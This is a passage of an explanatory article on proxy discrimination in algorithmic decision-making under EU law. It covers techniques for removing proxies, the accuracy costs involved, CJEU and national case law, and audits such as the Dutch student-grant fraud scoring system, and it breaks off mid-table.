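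The number of variables that count as proxies depends on how strong a link is required. Sharma looks for any value or range of a variable in which one group is over-represented, and measures how many times as common it is among members of the group as among other people. In Californian census data, about 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 11.7% of everyone. Lacking a diploma was therefore about 3.2 times as common in that group as among other people. With a cutoff of 3, education is a proxy for race. With a cutoff of 19, which Sharma uses elsewhere in the same paper, education would not count as a proxy unless the 29% rose to about 72%.

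Sharma chose both cutoffs for illustration, and the mathematics favours neither. A cutoff near 1 would catch almost every variable, which is the situation Goodman and Flaxman had in mind. A high cutoff gives a short, manageable list but leaves in many weak proxies whose effects can add up.

### Three ways to remove a proxy

Deleting a variable is only one option. The earlier pay example can illustrate the others. In it, an employer paid minority workers 500 euros a month less than majority workers with the same education. The majority workers had 10 or 14 years of education, and the minority workers had 8 or 12.

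The developer can calculate each variable's correlation with the sensitive trait and delete the variables above a cutoff. The correlation between education and minority membership is 0.45 (ignoring the sign), so education stays if the cutoff is 0.5. If the cutoff is 0.4, the developer deletes education, which leaves the model with no variables, and it proposes 1,850 euros for everyone.

But correlation can badly understate what a variable reveals. In this example, only minority workers have 8 or 12 years of education, so the number of years identifies the group exactly. A decision tree, which can treat each value separately, would reproduce the whole 700-euro gap. Sharma found the same problem in simulated data. One variable had a correlation of 0.02 with membership in a group that made up 20% of the population, yet within one range of its values, 78% of people belonged to that group.

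**Subtracting what the trait predicts.** The developer predicts the correlated variable from the sensitive trait and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values. Average education is 12 years in the majority and 10 in the minority, so the employer records how far each worker's education is above or below their group's average. Each group then has one worker at −2 and one at +2. The best-fitting line is 1,850 euros plus 100 for each year above the group average, and the gap between the groups' average predictions disappears. A year of education also adds 100 euros again, instead of the inflated 150 when only ethnicity was left out.

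But to score a new worker, the employer has to know the worker's ethnicity to choose which average to subtract. A lender that did this in a solely automated decision would be subject to the restrictions in Article 22(4). The method also removes only differences in averages. A flexible model could still infer the trait if education varied more within one group than another, or if several variables together revealed it.

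**Learning a representation.** One program, the encoder, converts the inputs into a new set of numbers. A second model predicts the outcome from those numbers, while a third, the adversary, tries to guess the trait from them. Training adjusts the encoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

The developer chooses λ, and a higher value puts more weight on hiding the trait and less on accuracy. The adversary keeps retraining too, ideally until it can do no better than chance. In the pay example, the encoder could merge 8 and 10 years into "lower" education, and 12 and 14 into "higher". Each level then contains as many majority as minority workers, so the adversary can't infer ethnicity from it. The employer pays new workers the past average for their level, either 1,650 or 2,050 euros, and doesn't need to know their ethnicity.

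| Worker | Past pay | Ethnicity dropped | Education dropped too | Group average subtracted, or levels merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 10 years | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,850 | 1,650 |
| Majority, 14 years | 2,400 | 2,300 | 1,850 | 2,050 |
| Minority, 8 years | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,850 | 1,650 |
| Minority, 12 years | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1,850 | 2,050 |
| Gap between group averages | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

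Real data rarely divide this neatly. Also, a representation that hides the trait from one adversary may still reveal it to a better one. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) therefore evaluates its adversarial method partly by how poorly an attacker can recover the trait, alongside accuracy and the gap in favourable decisions.

### How much accuracy removal costs

The size of the error depends on what the predictions are compared with. Compared with past pay, the model without ethnicity is wrong by 200 euros on average, and every method that closes the gap is wrong by 350. But past pay includes the penalty. Compared with what the same pay rule would give if the employer spread the penalty evenly over both groups, the model without ethnicity is wrong by 100 euros on average, and so is merging or subtracting. Dropping education is wrong by 200 because it discards real information.

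Most published trade-offs use the first kind of comparison. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the past decisions were biased. They also derived the minimum cost for a model that predicts perfectly and has to keep the number of favourable decisions the same:

loss of accuracy = 2 × p × (1 − p) × reduction in the gap

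Here *p* is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. If a minority makes up 20% of applicants, closing a gap of 15 percentage points in approval rates lowers accuracy by at least 4.8 points. Real models already make mistakes, and if they rank applicants by score, the developer can start with borderline cases, where a changed decision is often no worse than the original.

In their experiment on census incomes, Kamiran and Calders deleted sex and then the variables most correlated with it, one after another. Accuracy and the gap between predictions for men and women fell together. Almost all their alternatives, which kept the correlated variables but used data on sex to rebalance the training set, did better. One alternative duplicated some borderline cases and removed others, which reduced a decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points and its accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. That loss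 of accuracy is small, though predicting a low income for everybody would have scored 76.3%.

Sharma's results for a single variable are similar. Removing education from a model of Californian incomes lowered its score from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma's alternative keeps education but adds to each person's value a correction that a program calculates from the other variables. At three settings that reduced how much education revealed about race, this avoided between 51% and 89% of the drop in score that removal caused. The correction reduces only what education reveals by itself, so the other variables together still reveal as much about race as before.

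Removing education reduced the algorithm's performance only slightly, but removing all the variables correlated with the sensitive trait would probably reduce it more. Losing one variable does little harm when others contain much of the same information, but those others may also reveal the trait, in which case the developer has to remove them too.

Other recent comparisons are harder to generalise from. *FairContrast* (2025) found that some competing methods reached a smaller gap between groups in census data only with a significant loss of accuracy. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) used 21 datasets in which removing a variable left its influence in place, and removing everything it predicted made the model worse. But its benchmark included only datasets where removal meaningfully worsened the model, so it can't show how often that happens.

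Removing correlated variables is most useful when the past results are biased. Ceccon and colleagues took census data and relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the training set as low earners. When the model was tested on unaltered data, this relabelling had widened the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women it correctly identified from 8 to 21 percentage points. In the employment data, where proxies for ethnicity were weak, the same kind of relabelling had no effect. Biased labels did less damage when the researchers removed the strongest proxies one by one.

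These results suggest that Goodman and Flaxman overstated how much removing correlated variables harms a model. Removing strong proxies usually makes a model somewhat worse but far from useless. They were right, however, about the broadest literal reading of the GDPR's limits, because a developer who deleted every variable correlated at all with sensitive data would have almost nothing left.

### Finding proxies requires the trait

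All three methods start with data on the trait. A developer cannot calculate the correlation between postcode and ethnicity, subtract a group average or train an adversary without knowing which people belong to which group. Sharma's finished model runs without such data, but the developer needs them, or an estimate, to identify the proxies and learn the correction. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves formally that no variable can qualify as a proxy if the background knowledge about a decision does not mention the protected variable. This result follows almost directly from the paper's definition of a proxy, but the definition is sensible.

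This is a problem for the exclusion argument, because to exclude ethnicity thoroughly, the lender has to collect the data that exclusion was supposed to make unnecessary. The lender could keep the data out of the scoring model and use it only for testing, but it would still need an Article 9 exception.

This problem has partial solutions. Reviewers can spot some proxies by judgment, such as a field recording whether someone is a husband or a wife. Public statistics can reveal others, and Vilarino and Vicente needed only the census to show that the postcode was acting as a proxy. But no census records the ethnic composition of people who shop at night or use a particular phone, and Goodman and Flaxman expected large datasets to contain links of that kind.

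A lender could also estimate each applicant's ethnicity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair with respect to an estimated trait and still unfair with respect to the real one. Suppose the lender counts every applicant from a postcode as a minority applicant because 60% of its residents belong to a minority. It could equalise the average score between that postcode and the rest of the city, and still give minority applicants lower scores than their neighbours.

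According to *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020), US law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex but largely prohibits other consumer lenders from doing so, partly because regulators feared that the records would make discrimination easier. A mortgage lender can therefore test directly whether its variables correlate with race or sex. The car lender Ally Financial had no such records, so the regulator compensating its minority customers had to estimate who they were from surnames and addresses, and some white borrowers received cheques.

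### Keeping the variables that are justified

A more moderate proposal is to remove only the proxies that have no justified link to the decision. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) calls the variables that may stay "explanatory attributes". For a model that sets salaries, working hours could qualify even though they correlate with gender, while being a husband or wife would not. *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction for university admissions, where an applicant's choice of a competitive subject, but not their postcode, can explain a lower admission rate.

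Once someone has drawn the line, the survey's formula divides a gap into explained and unexplained parts. Suppose 70% of men and 40% of women work full-time, and the rest part-time. Averaged over the two sexes, the rate of favourable decisions is 60% for full-time workers and 20% for part-time workers. The difference in working hours then explains 0.3 × (60 − 20) = 12 percentage points of the gap between men and women. If that gap is 20 points, 8 remain unexplained.

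This is closer than blanket removal to what most people mean by fairness, and it loses less accuracy. But a justified variable can still have an unjustified weight, and choosing whether to keep or delete the variable doesn't correct that. Education, for example, is a good reason for higher pay, but in the model without ethnicity, each year of it was worth 150 euros instead of 100.

The harder problem is who decides what is justified. Tolan describes legitimate characteristics as ones that predict the outcome well but not the protected trait. This covers only the easy cases, because a variable that isn't a proxy needs no rule. People disagree about variables that predict both. The survey accepts working hours for setting salaries, while the ICO uses them to show how a redundancy model could discriminate against women. A postcode is unacceptable in the admissions example, but Calders and Verwer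 consider it useful in lending.

In practice, the organisation that uses the model often decides which correlated variables to remove. Sharma reports that US practitioners keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and complain that regulators give no concrete guidance. The practitioners accept credit scores, for example, even though these clearly differ between demographic groups. Sharma suggests that each organisation should set its own cutoff, perhaps by checking how much the variables it already accepts reveal about sensitive traits. That would make the cutoffs consistent, but it would also build existing practice into the standard, and a lender has an interest in finding its most profitable variables acceptable.

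*Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) gives the example of a bank that refuses credit to women more often because most of them have low salaries. Statistics can show how much of the difference salary accounts for, but the paper leaves it to lawyers to decide whether salary is an acceptable reason under equality law.

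## Why a model without sensitive variables can still discriminate in law

EU equality law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination, and a company can discriminate indirectly without knowing anyone's sex or ethnic origin. The third premise of the exclusion argument, that a decision not based on a trait does not discriminate on it, is therefore wrong as a statement of that law, although it describes direct discrimination fairly well.

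The premise that leaving out a trait prevents discrimination fits American law better than EU law, which may partly explain its popularity among computer scientists. In the US, "disparate treatment", the counterpart of direct discrimination, requires either an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the trait. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that most scholars have therefore assumed a developer avoids it by leaving the trait out, and argue that direct discrimination in EU law is considerably broader. Exclusion is not a complete answer in the US either, because American law also recognises "disparate impact", the counterpart of indirect discrimination.

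### Which traits the law protects, and where

Four directives contain most of EU equality law. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin in most areas of life. Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Directive 2006/54 covers sex discrimination at work, and Directive 2004/113 covers it in goods and services. Member states must turn these directives into national law, and many protect more traits in more situations than the directives require.

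| Trait | Special category data under the GDPR? | Where the four directives prohibit discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Work, education, health care, social protection, goods and services, housing |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Work |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Work |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Work |
| Other health conditions | Yes | Nowhere |
| Political opinions | Yes | Nowhere |
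| Trade union membership | Yes | Nowhere |
| Sex | No | Work, goods and services |
| Age | No | Work |
| Nationality | No | Nowhere (other EU rules protect EU citizens) |

Article 21 of the Charter has a longer, open-ended list of protected grounds, but it binds only the EU's institutions and the member states when they implement EU law, although the CJEU has allowed people to rely on it against private employers in disputes that a directive already covers. Article 21 does not extend the directives to new areas.

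Ethnic origin is the only trait in the table that is both special category data and protected when someone applies for a loan. Under these directives alone, a lender could charge Catholics more. The Commission proposed a directive in 2008 to close this gap, but it needed the unanimous agreement of the member states and did not get it.

For most consumer loans, a newer law largely fills the gap. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids credit conditions that discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, though lenders may still set different conditions when objective criteria justify them. It also forbids lenders to use special category data when they assess whether a consumer can repay. A scoring model for these loans therefore may not use ethnicity, even if the applicant consents under the GDPR. Complying with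 this ban does not show that the model's remaining variables are lawful.

### Direct discrimination, and a case where the law requires exclusion

A company discriminates directly if, on grounds of a protected characteristic, it treats one person less favourably than it treats, has treated or would treat another in a comparable situation. The other person can be hypothetical, so a court may ask whether a lender would have approved a woman's application if it had come from a man. The company's motives do not matter, and the directives allow only a few exceptions, such as for a job that genuinely requires a particular characteristic. The rules are less strict mainly for age, where employers can justify some differences in treatment by legitimate aims of employment policy.

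Accuracy is not one of the exceptions, as the CJEU showed in *Test-Achats* (C-236/09), decided on 1 March 2011. Directive 2004/113 prohibited insurers from setting different premiums for men and women, but let member states exempt them if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law. The Court observed that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, yet set no end date for the exemption. It held that an exemption that could last indefinitely was incompatible with the goal of equal treatment, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court did so even though sex helps to predict insurance claims, as Weerts and colleagues point out.

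*Test-Achats* is the best legal authority for leaving a sensitive variable out of a model, but it did not require insurers to remove proxies for sex. In guidelines on the judgment, the Commission said that insurers could still charge more for cars with large engines, even though men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. It also said that insurers could still collect data on sex and use them internally, for example to monitor their overall risk, as long as the data did not affect an individual customer's price.

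A Finnish tribunal reached a similar result on credit scoring in 2018. Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit for an online purchase because of statistics about people who shared traits with him, including sex, mother tongue and place of residence, without assessing his own finances. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found this discriminatory and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

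### Indirect discrimination, element by element

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. It is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose that a lender's model does not use ethnicity as an input, and that the lender refuses everyone who scores below 640. This rule approves 60% of majority applicants and 45% of minority applicants.

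The neutral criterion could be the cutoff, the postcode or the scoring model as a whole. A claimant would probably choose the whole model, because its results are the easiest to measure. If the lender then has to justify the model, though, the individual inputs matter, because it may have a good reason for using some of them but not others.

The comparison is normally between groups of people to whom the rule applies. Here those people are loan applicants, so census figures for the city are only indirect evidence. If the minority applicants also have lower incomes on average, the disadvantage remains, but the lender can raise the income difference when it tries to justify the rule.

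EU law sets no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage". In *Seymour-Smith*, a 1999 case about a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The CJEU said this gap did not appear large enough, but that a smaller gap could be evidence if it persisted over a long period. The ratio of those two rates is 0.89, while the lender's is 0.75. The 0.8 threshold that computer scientists often apply to this ratio has no legal status in the EU, so passing or failing it does not settle whether a model is lawful.

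Predicting repayment is a legitimate aim. The lender must also show that its model is appropriate, meaning that it actually predicts repayment, and necessary. Suppose that a version without the postcode approves 58% of majority applicants and 52% of minority applicants, and that the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 5.0% to 5.1%. The lender would have ten more defaults per 10,000 loans, and the gap in approval rates would shrink from 15 percentage points to 6. It would then be hard to call the postcode necessary. If the default rate rose to 8% instead, the lender would have a much better case for using the postcode.

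Equality law has a way to decide which correlated variables a company may keep, but no list of them. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had excluded most part-time staff from its pension scheme, which affected far more women than men. The CJEU said the store had to show that the exclusion met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary for meeting it.

The test for indirect discrimination does not depend on the lender's intentions. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, concludes that companies cannot escape the prohibition by proving that they did not mean to discriminate, because the effect is what counts. The definition also does not mention use of the protected trait. Indirect discrimination differs from direct discrimination because it involves a neutral criterion, so a lender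 that proves its model has no ethnicity field only establishes part of the claimant's case.

### Who has to prove it

Under all four directives, a claimant need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The company must then prove that it did not discriminate, and it loses if the evidence remains unclear.

Even this first step is difficult for someone an algorithm has turned down. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The customer cannot see why, or whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women, and the bank itself may not know. The GDPR's information rights cover only the customer's own refusal.

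Two CJEU judgments ease the problem of proving discrimination but do not solve it. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements that staff could not understand. The Court held that if women showed that they earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its opaque system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant wanted to know whom the company had hired and why. The Court found that she had no right to this information, but that the company's refusal to disclose anything could count against it.

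*Danfoss* shows the risk of lending with a model that nobody can explain. If a campaign group shows that a lender refuses minority applicants more often, the lender must explain the gap, and it cannot do so by saying that its software has no access to applicants' ethnicity. Without data on ethnicity, the lender would also struggle to challenge the group's figures or to show that no less harmful model was available.

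### Cases about where people live or were born

The CJEU has decided three important cases about criteria that resemble a postcode. The first, *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), arose in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In most places, the electricity company CHEZ installed meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In one mainly Roma district, it put them at six or seven metres, saying that residents tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop there, complained that she could not read her meter to check her bills.

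The Court held that Nikolova, who was not Roma, could claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It also held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The CJEU left that question to the Bulgarian court but pointed to relevant evidence. CHEZ used the high meters only in districts known as Roma, had claimed that mainly Roma damaged meters, and had offered no proof of the damage, saying it was common knowledge. Even if the discrimination was only indirect, the practice would be unlawful if the company could prevent fraud in some other way, or if the harm to residents was excessive. The Court considered the practice offensive and stigmatising because it treated a whole district as suspects for years.

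In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), the CJEU ruled for the lender. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied for a car loan with his partner, who was born in Denmark. The lender asked only him for an extra identity document, because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries. The court found no direct discrimination, because ethnic origin depends on several factors and nobody can presume it from a country of birth alone. It found no indirect discrimination either, because the rule affected everyone born outside those countries and did not put any particular ethnic group at a disadvantage.

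If that reasoning applied generally, companies could freely discriminate against foreigners as long as they did so broadly. The third case, C-417/23, removes most of that difficulty. In that case, decided on 18 December 2025, the Court considered a Danish law that requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in certain poor neighbourhoods, which often leads to evictions. A neighbourhood qualifies if it meets two of four criteria on employment, crime, education and income, and if for five years more than half its residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". According to Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, the vast majority of the people affected in the cases before the Court were Danish citizens.

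The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2025) noted in its judgment that the immigrant criterion appeared decisive. A neighbourhood that met all four social criteria needed no plan if the residents counted under the immigrant criterion made up 50% or less of its population. Place of birth, parents' place of birth and nationality are each neutral alone, but the law combined them in a complex way, and such a combination can be based on ethnic origin. It made no difference that the criterion covered many ethnic groups, or that other people lived in the same neighbourhoods. Indirect discrimination also does not require the disadvantage to fall on a single ethnic group, as the CJEU's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), explains.

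Under the operative part of the ruling in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the Danish law is direct discrimination if the legislature based it on the ethnic origin of most residents and it treats everyone in these neighbourhoods less favourably than people in comparable ones. Otherwise it may be indirect discrimination, which Denmark could still justify. The Court left the Danish courts to decide which it was. Advocate General Ćapeta had gone further and told the Court that the law was direct discrimination.

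On 23 November 2026, the Danish Supreme Court ruled on the same criterion in a case from another estate, Nøjsomhed in Helsingør. Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) reports that a housing association told tenants in seven stairwells in January 2020 that they had to move. The Court found that the evictions were not direct discrimination and that nothing in the case gave it grounds to find indirect discrimination. The Court's own summary, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), describes the law's use of the criterion as neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

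This outcome is surprising given the CJEU's comments on the criterion, but the CJEU had left the decision to the national courts. The European judgment matters more for the lender, because courts in every member state must follow its interpretation of the directive. That interpretation makes it harder to argue that a combination of neutral fields can never amount to ethnic origin, though the Danish ruling shows that a claimant can still lose on the facts.

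### Rulings on algorithms

The best-known European judgment on an algorithm that ignored people's circumstances comes from Bologna. Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts each Monday through an app, which opened at 11:00 for those with the best statistics and at 15:00 or 17:00 for the rest, when the best shifts had often gone. The statistics measured how often riders worked at the busiest times and how reliably they turned up for booked shifts. Riders who cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift lost points, whether they were ill, looking after a child, on strike or unwilling to work.

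Three trade unions sued Deliveroo, and on 31 December 2020 the court ruled for them and ordered the company to pay them 50,000 euros. It held that treating all absences alike was indirect discrimination, because the system penalised riders who took part in strikes. Italian law protects people's beliefs, which the court took to include trade union beliefs. The system could take the reason for an absence into account, and did so when a rider had an accident at work or the app failed. The court therefore treated its failure to do so in other cases as the company's choice.

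The judgment contradicts the third premise because the ranking discriminated by treating all absences alike, whatever the reason. Its legal basis is less secure outside Italy. In 2022, the CJEU said that Directive 2000/78 does not cover political or trade union beliefs, so riders who strike elsewhere would need protection under national law. Riders who missed shifts because of a disability or childcare could rely on EU law more easily.

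On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job advertisements to Facebook users in the Netherlands, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements in several countries to test who would see them. Facebook showed those for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, KVIA reports. The Institute put the burden of proof on Meta, which did not meet it. Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

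The Institute's opinions are not binding and carry less authority than a court judgment, but France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about Facebook's job advertisements in October 2025. The duty to monitor also matters to the argument for excluding sensitive data, because Meta could only have met it by comparing what women and men saw. Dutch fraud-detection systems have led to similar findings about ethnic origin.

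### Whether a close proxy is direct discrimination

If a lender's model uses postcodes that act as a proxy for ethnicity, a court could classify this as direct or indirect discrimination. The classification often decides the case, because the lender can defend indirect discrimination by showing that postcodes are necessary for predicting repayment, but has almost no defence to direct discrimination.

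The clearest case is deliberate concealment. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe a company that wants to reject people of a certain ethnicity. It uses car, postcode and years of birth to identify a group in which 90% of people have dark skin, and rejects that group. Under *CHEZ*, this is direct discrimination because ethnic origin determined the decision, even though 10% of the people rejected had light skin.

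A trained model has no reasons of this kind, so Weerts and colleagues turn to other cases in which the CJEU found direct discrimination because a criterion was "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant, and the Court treated this as sex discrimination. Similarly, a credit model that gives married applicants higher scores would discriminate directly by sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry.

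Weerts and colleagues propose a test with two parts. The first, proxy capacity, requires that an input or combination of inputs be inextricably linked to the characteristic. The second, proxy use, requires that the model apply the proxy in a way that significantly influences the person's result. Both are necessary, because software may be able to work out skin colour from photographs of faces without that affecting what it does with them.

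It is hard to decide when a link is inextricable. British courts require an exact correspondence, so that everyone whom the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic. In their classic case, *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool was free for people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man. The CJEU is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on conspicuous, large religious, political or philosophical signs could discriminate directly by religion, although some people might wear such signs for political reasons.

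Weerts and colleagues suggest that these cases share a causal test. The 61-year-old swimmer would have reached pension age if he had not been a man. An ordinary postcode would usually fail this test, since most districts have many residents of every ethnic origin and a person's address depends on much besides ethnicity. A 60% chance that an applicant belongs to a minority would therefore support only a claim of indirect discrimination.

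In the earlier pay example, the tests of exact correspondence and causation can give different answers. A flexible model could identify the minority workers by their years of education, so everyone it penalised would belong to the minority, as the British test requires. But a worker might well have had 12 years of education whatever their ethnicity, so the causal test would point to indirect discrimination. No court has had to choose between the two tests for a model like this.

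The question is harder when a model combines several neutral facts. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that once admitted only boys. Attendance alone now reveals little about a person's sex, but attendance combined with being over a certain age identifies men. They expect courts to accept at least some combinations as proxies, and the Danish housing judgment supports them, since its criterion combined several neutral facts. But a legislature chose that combination and its reasons were on record, whereas a model may find thousands of combinations that nobody has examined.

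Overall statistics can also hide an exact link. In the American census data on income, Weerts and colleagues found that the family relationship field scored only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sex. Yet two of the field's values, "husband" and "wife", are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. In the same data, everyone born in Laos was Asian or a Pacific Islander, but there were only 23 of them, and after *Jyske Finans* a court would be unlikely to treat a country of birth as equivalent to an ethnic origin.

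A wider definition of direct discrimination would help people harmed by such systems, because companies could not justify the harm by pointing to better predictions. But if every statistical proxy counted, almost every credit model would be unlawful, whatever its justification. The narrower view, which covers only proxies that are used deliberately or are very closely linked to a sensitive characteristic, fits the cases better. Under that view, removing the sensitive variable may well avoid direct discrimination in most models, but the company then has to justify the results.

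### Whether correcting a model is itself discrimination

A lender that finds a gap between ethnic groups and wants to close it has a legal problem, because equality law forbids the lender from treating people differently by ethnicity to do so. How serious the problem is depends on how the lender uses ethnicity.

Measuring results by ethnic group does not treat anybody less favourably, so equality law offers few grounds for objecting to it. Whether data protection law permits the lender to hold the necessary data is a separate question.

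At the other extreme, the lender could use separate cutoffs, keeping 640 for majority applicants and lowering it to 620 for minority applicants. A majority applicant with a score of 630 would then be refused a loan that she would have got if she had belonged to the minority. This is direct discrimination unless an exception applies. The main possible exception is positive action, because all four directives leave room for measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. But these provisions are addressed to member states, so a private lender would normally need support in national law.

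The CJEU's main judgments on positive action are about sex and jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because an employer could still choose the man for specific reasons in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a less qualified candidate from the underrepresented sex. A fixed bonus of 20 points in an automated system does not allow the individual assessment that made the *Marschall* rule lawful.

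The lender might reply that the bonus corrects an error. If minority applicants with a score of 620 repay as often as majority applicants with 640, they are equally qualified for a loan. This is a good argument about fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues would accept it. In EU law, however, it conflicts with *Test-Achats*, where the insurers' figures on men and women were also accurate. EU law accepts some inaccurate prices to stop companies sorting customers by sex. The American lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited, for example, charged women too much for their actual risk because its model left gender out. If a European lender added gender to lower women's rates, it would treat men with otherwise identical applications less favourably.

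Some methods fall between these extremes and use the trait only in development. In the pay example, Žliobaitė's procedure used data on ethnicity to find the true value of a year's education, then applied one rule to everyone. Under that rule, a majority worker with 14 years of education gets 2,150 euros, down from 2,300 under the model that left ethnicity out. He could complain that the employer changed the rule because of ethnicity and that the change lowered his pay.

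The US Supreme Court accepted a comparable complaint in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored highly enough for promotion. But those firefighters had already taken the exam, and some had earned the results the city withdrew, whereas nobody has earned the output of a model still in development. The corrected model also treats a minority worker with 14 years of education exactly like the majority worker, and the extra 150 euros came from a distorted estimate.

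Under the test for indirect discrimination, courts consider whether a company could have achieved its aim by less harmful means. A company can answer this only if it compares models by their effects on different groups and is free to choose the better one. If that choice were direct discrimination, the bans on direct and indirect discrimination would conflict. The more convincing view is therefore that a developer may use a protected trait to choose or train a model that then applies the same rule to everyone. The CJEU has not yet ruled on this.

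The dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm, which learned from users' past choices, disadvantaged people with dark skin or a non-Dutch background. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could intervene. In September 2023, the Institute answered that Breeze was both allowed and obliged to adjust the algorithm to prevent discrimination.

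## Four Dutch fraud-detection systems and what audits found

Dutch public bodies have used scoring systems to look for fraud in student grants, childcare benefits and welfare. Auditors, regulators and journalists have examined four of these systems closely enough to test the argument that leaving sensitive data out of an algorithm satisfies the GDPR. The student grants agency left ethnic origin out of its system. The tax administration included nationality, and Rotterdam included gender and language skills. Amsterdam left sensitive variables out and tested its model for bias before using it on real applicants.

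### Student grants: three inputs and no data on origin

Dutch students who live away from home can get about 200 euros a month more than those who live with their parents, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a scoring rule to pick out students who might be claiming the larger grant while living at home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rule worked. Its inputs were the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. Students in vocational education, younger students and those living close to their parents got higher scores. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated anyone with 60 or more as high risk. Employees then followed written instructions to decide whom to investigate.

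This was a fixed rule without machine learning. Age was the only protected characteristic among its inputs, which did not include ethnic origin, nationality or place of birth.

In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about the students they were defending against DUO. Of these 376 students, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background, according to a study DUO later commissioned from the non-profit Algorithm Audit. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checked, so the figure was only a warning sign. DUO first made the exclusion argument, replying that origin played no role in detection because the algorithm did not contain it, according to Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused*.

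DUO could not check its claim because it had no records of students' origin. The first investigations relied on surnames and neighbourhoods instead. The education ministry then admitted that home visits were more likely for students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" and for those in neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024). The accountancy firm PwC concluded that the system had led indirectly to discrimination. On 1 March 2024, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised on behalf of the government.

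Two months later, on 6 May 2024, Statistics Netherlands gave DUO and Algorithm Audit better figures. These were group-level data on students' origin at several steps of the process, for five years between 2014 and 2022. Statistics Netherlands counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups of fewer than ten, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned the origin of any individual student.

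The three inputs allowed only 160 combinations once students with an unknown distance were set aside, and the auditors had the share of students with a non-European background for each. Holstege and colleagues used a clustering program, which did not use data on origin, to sort the 214,599 remaining students of 2014 into three groups:

| Group | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
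|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
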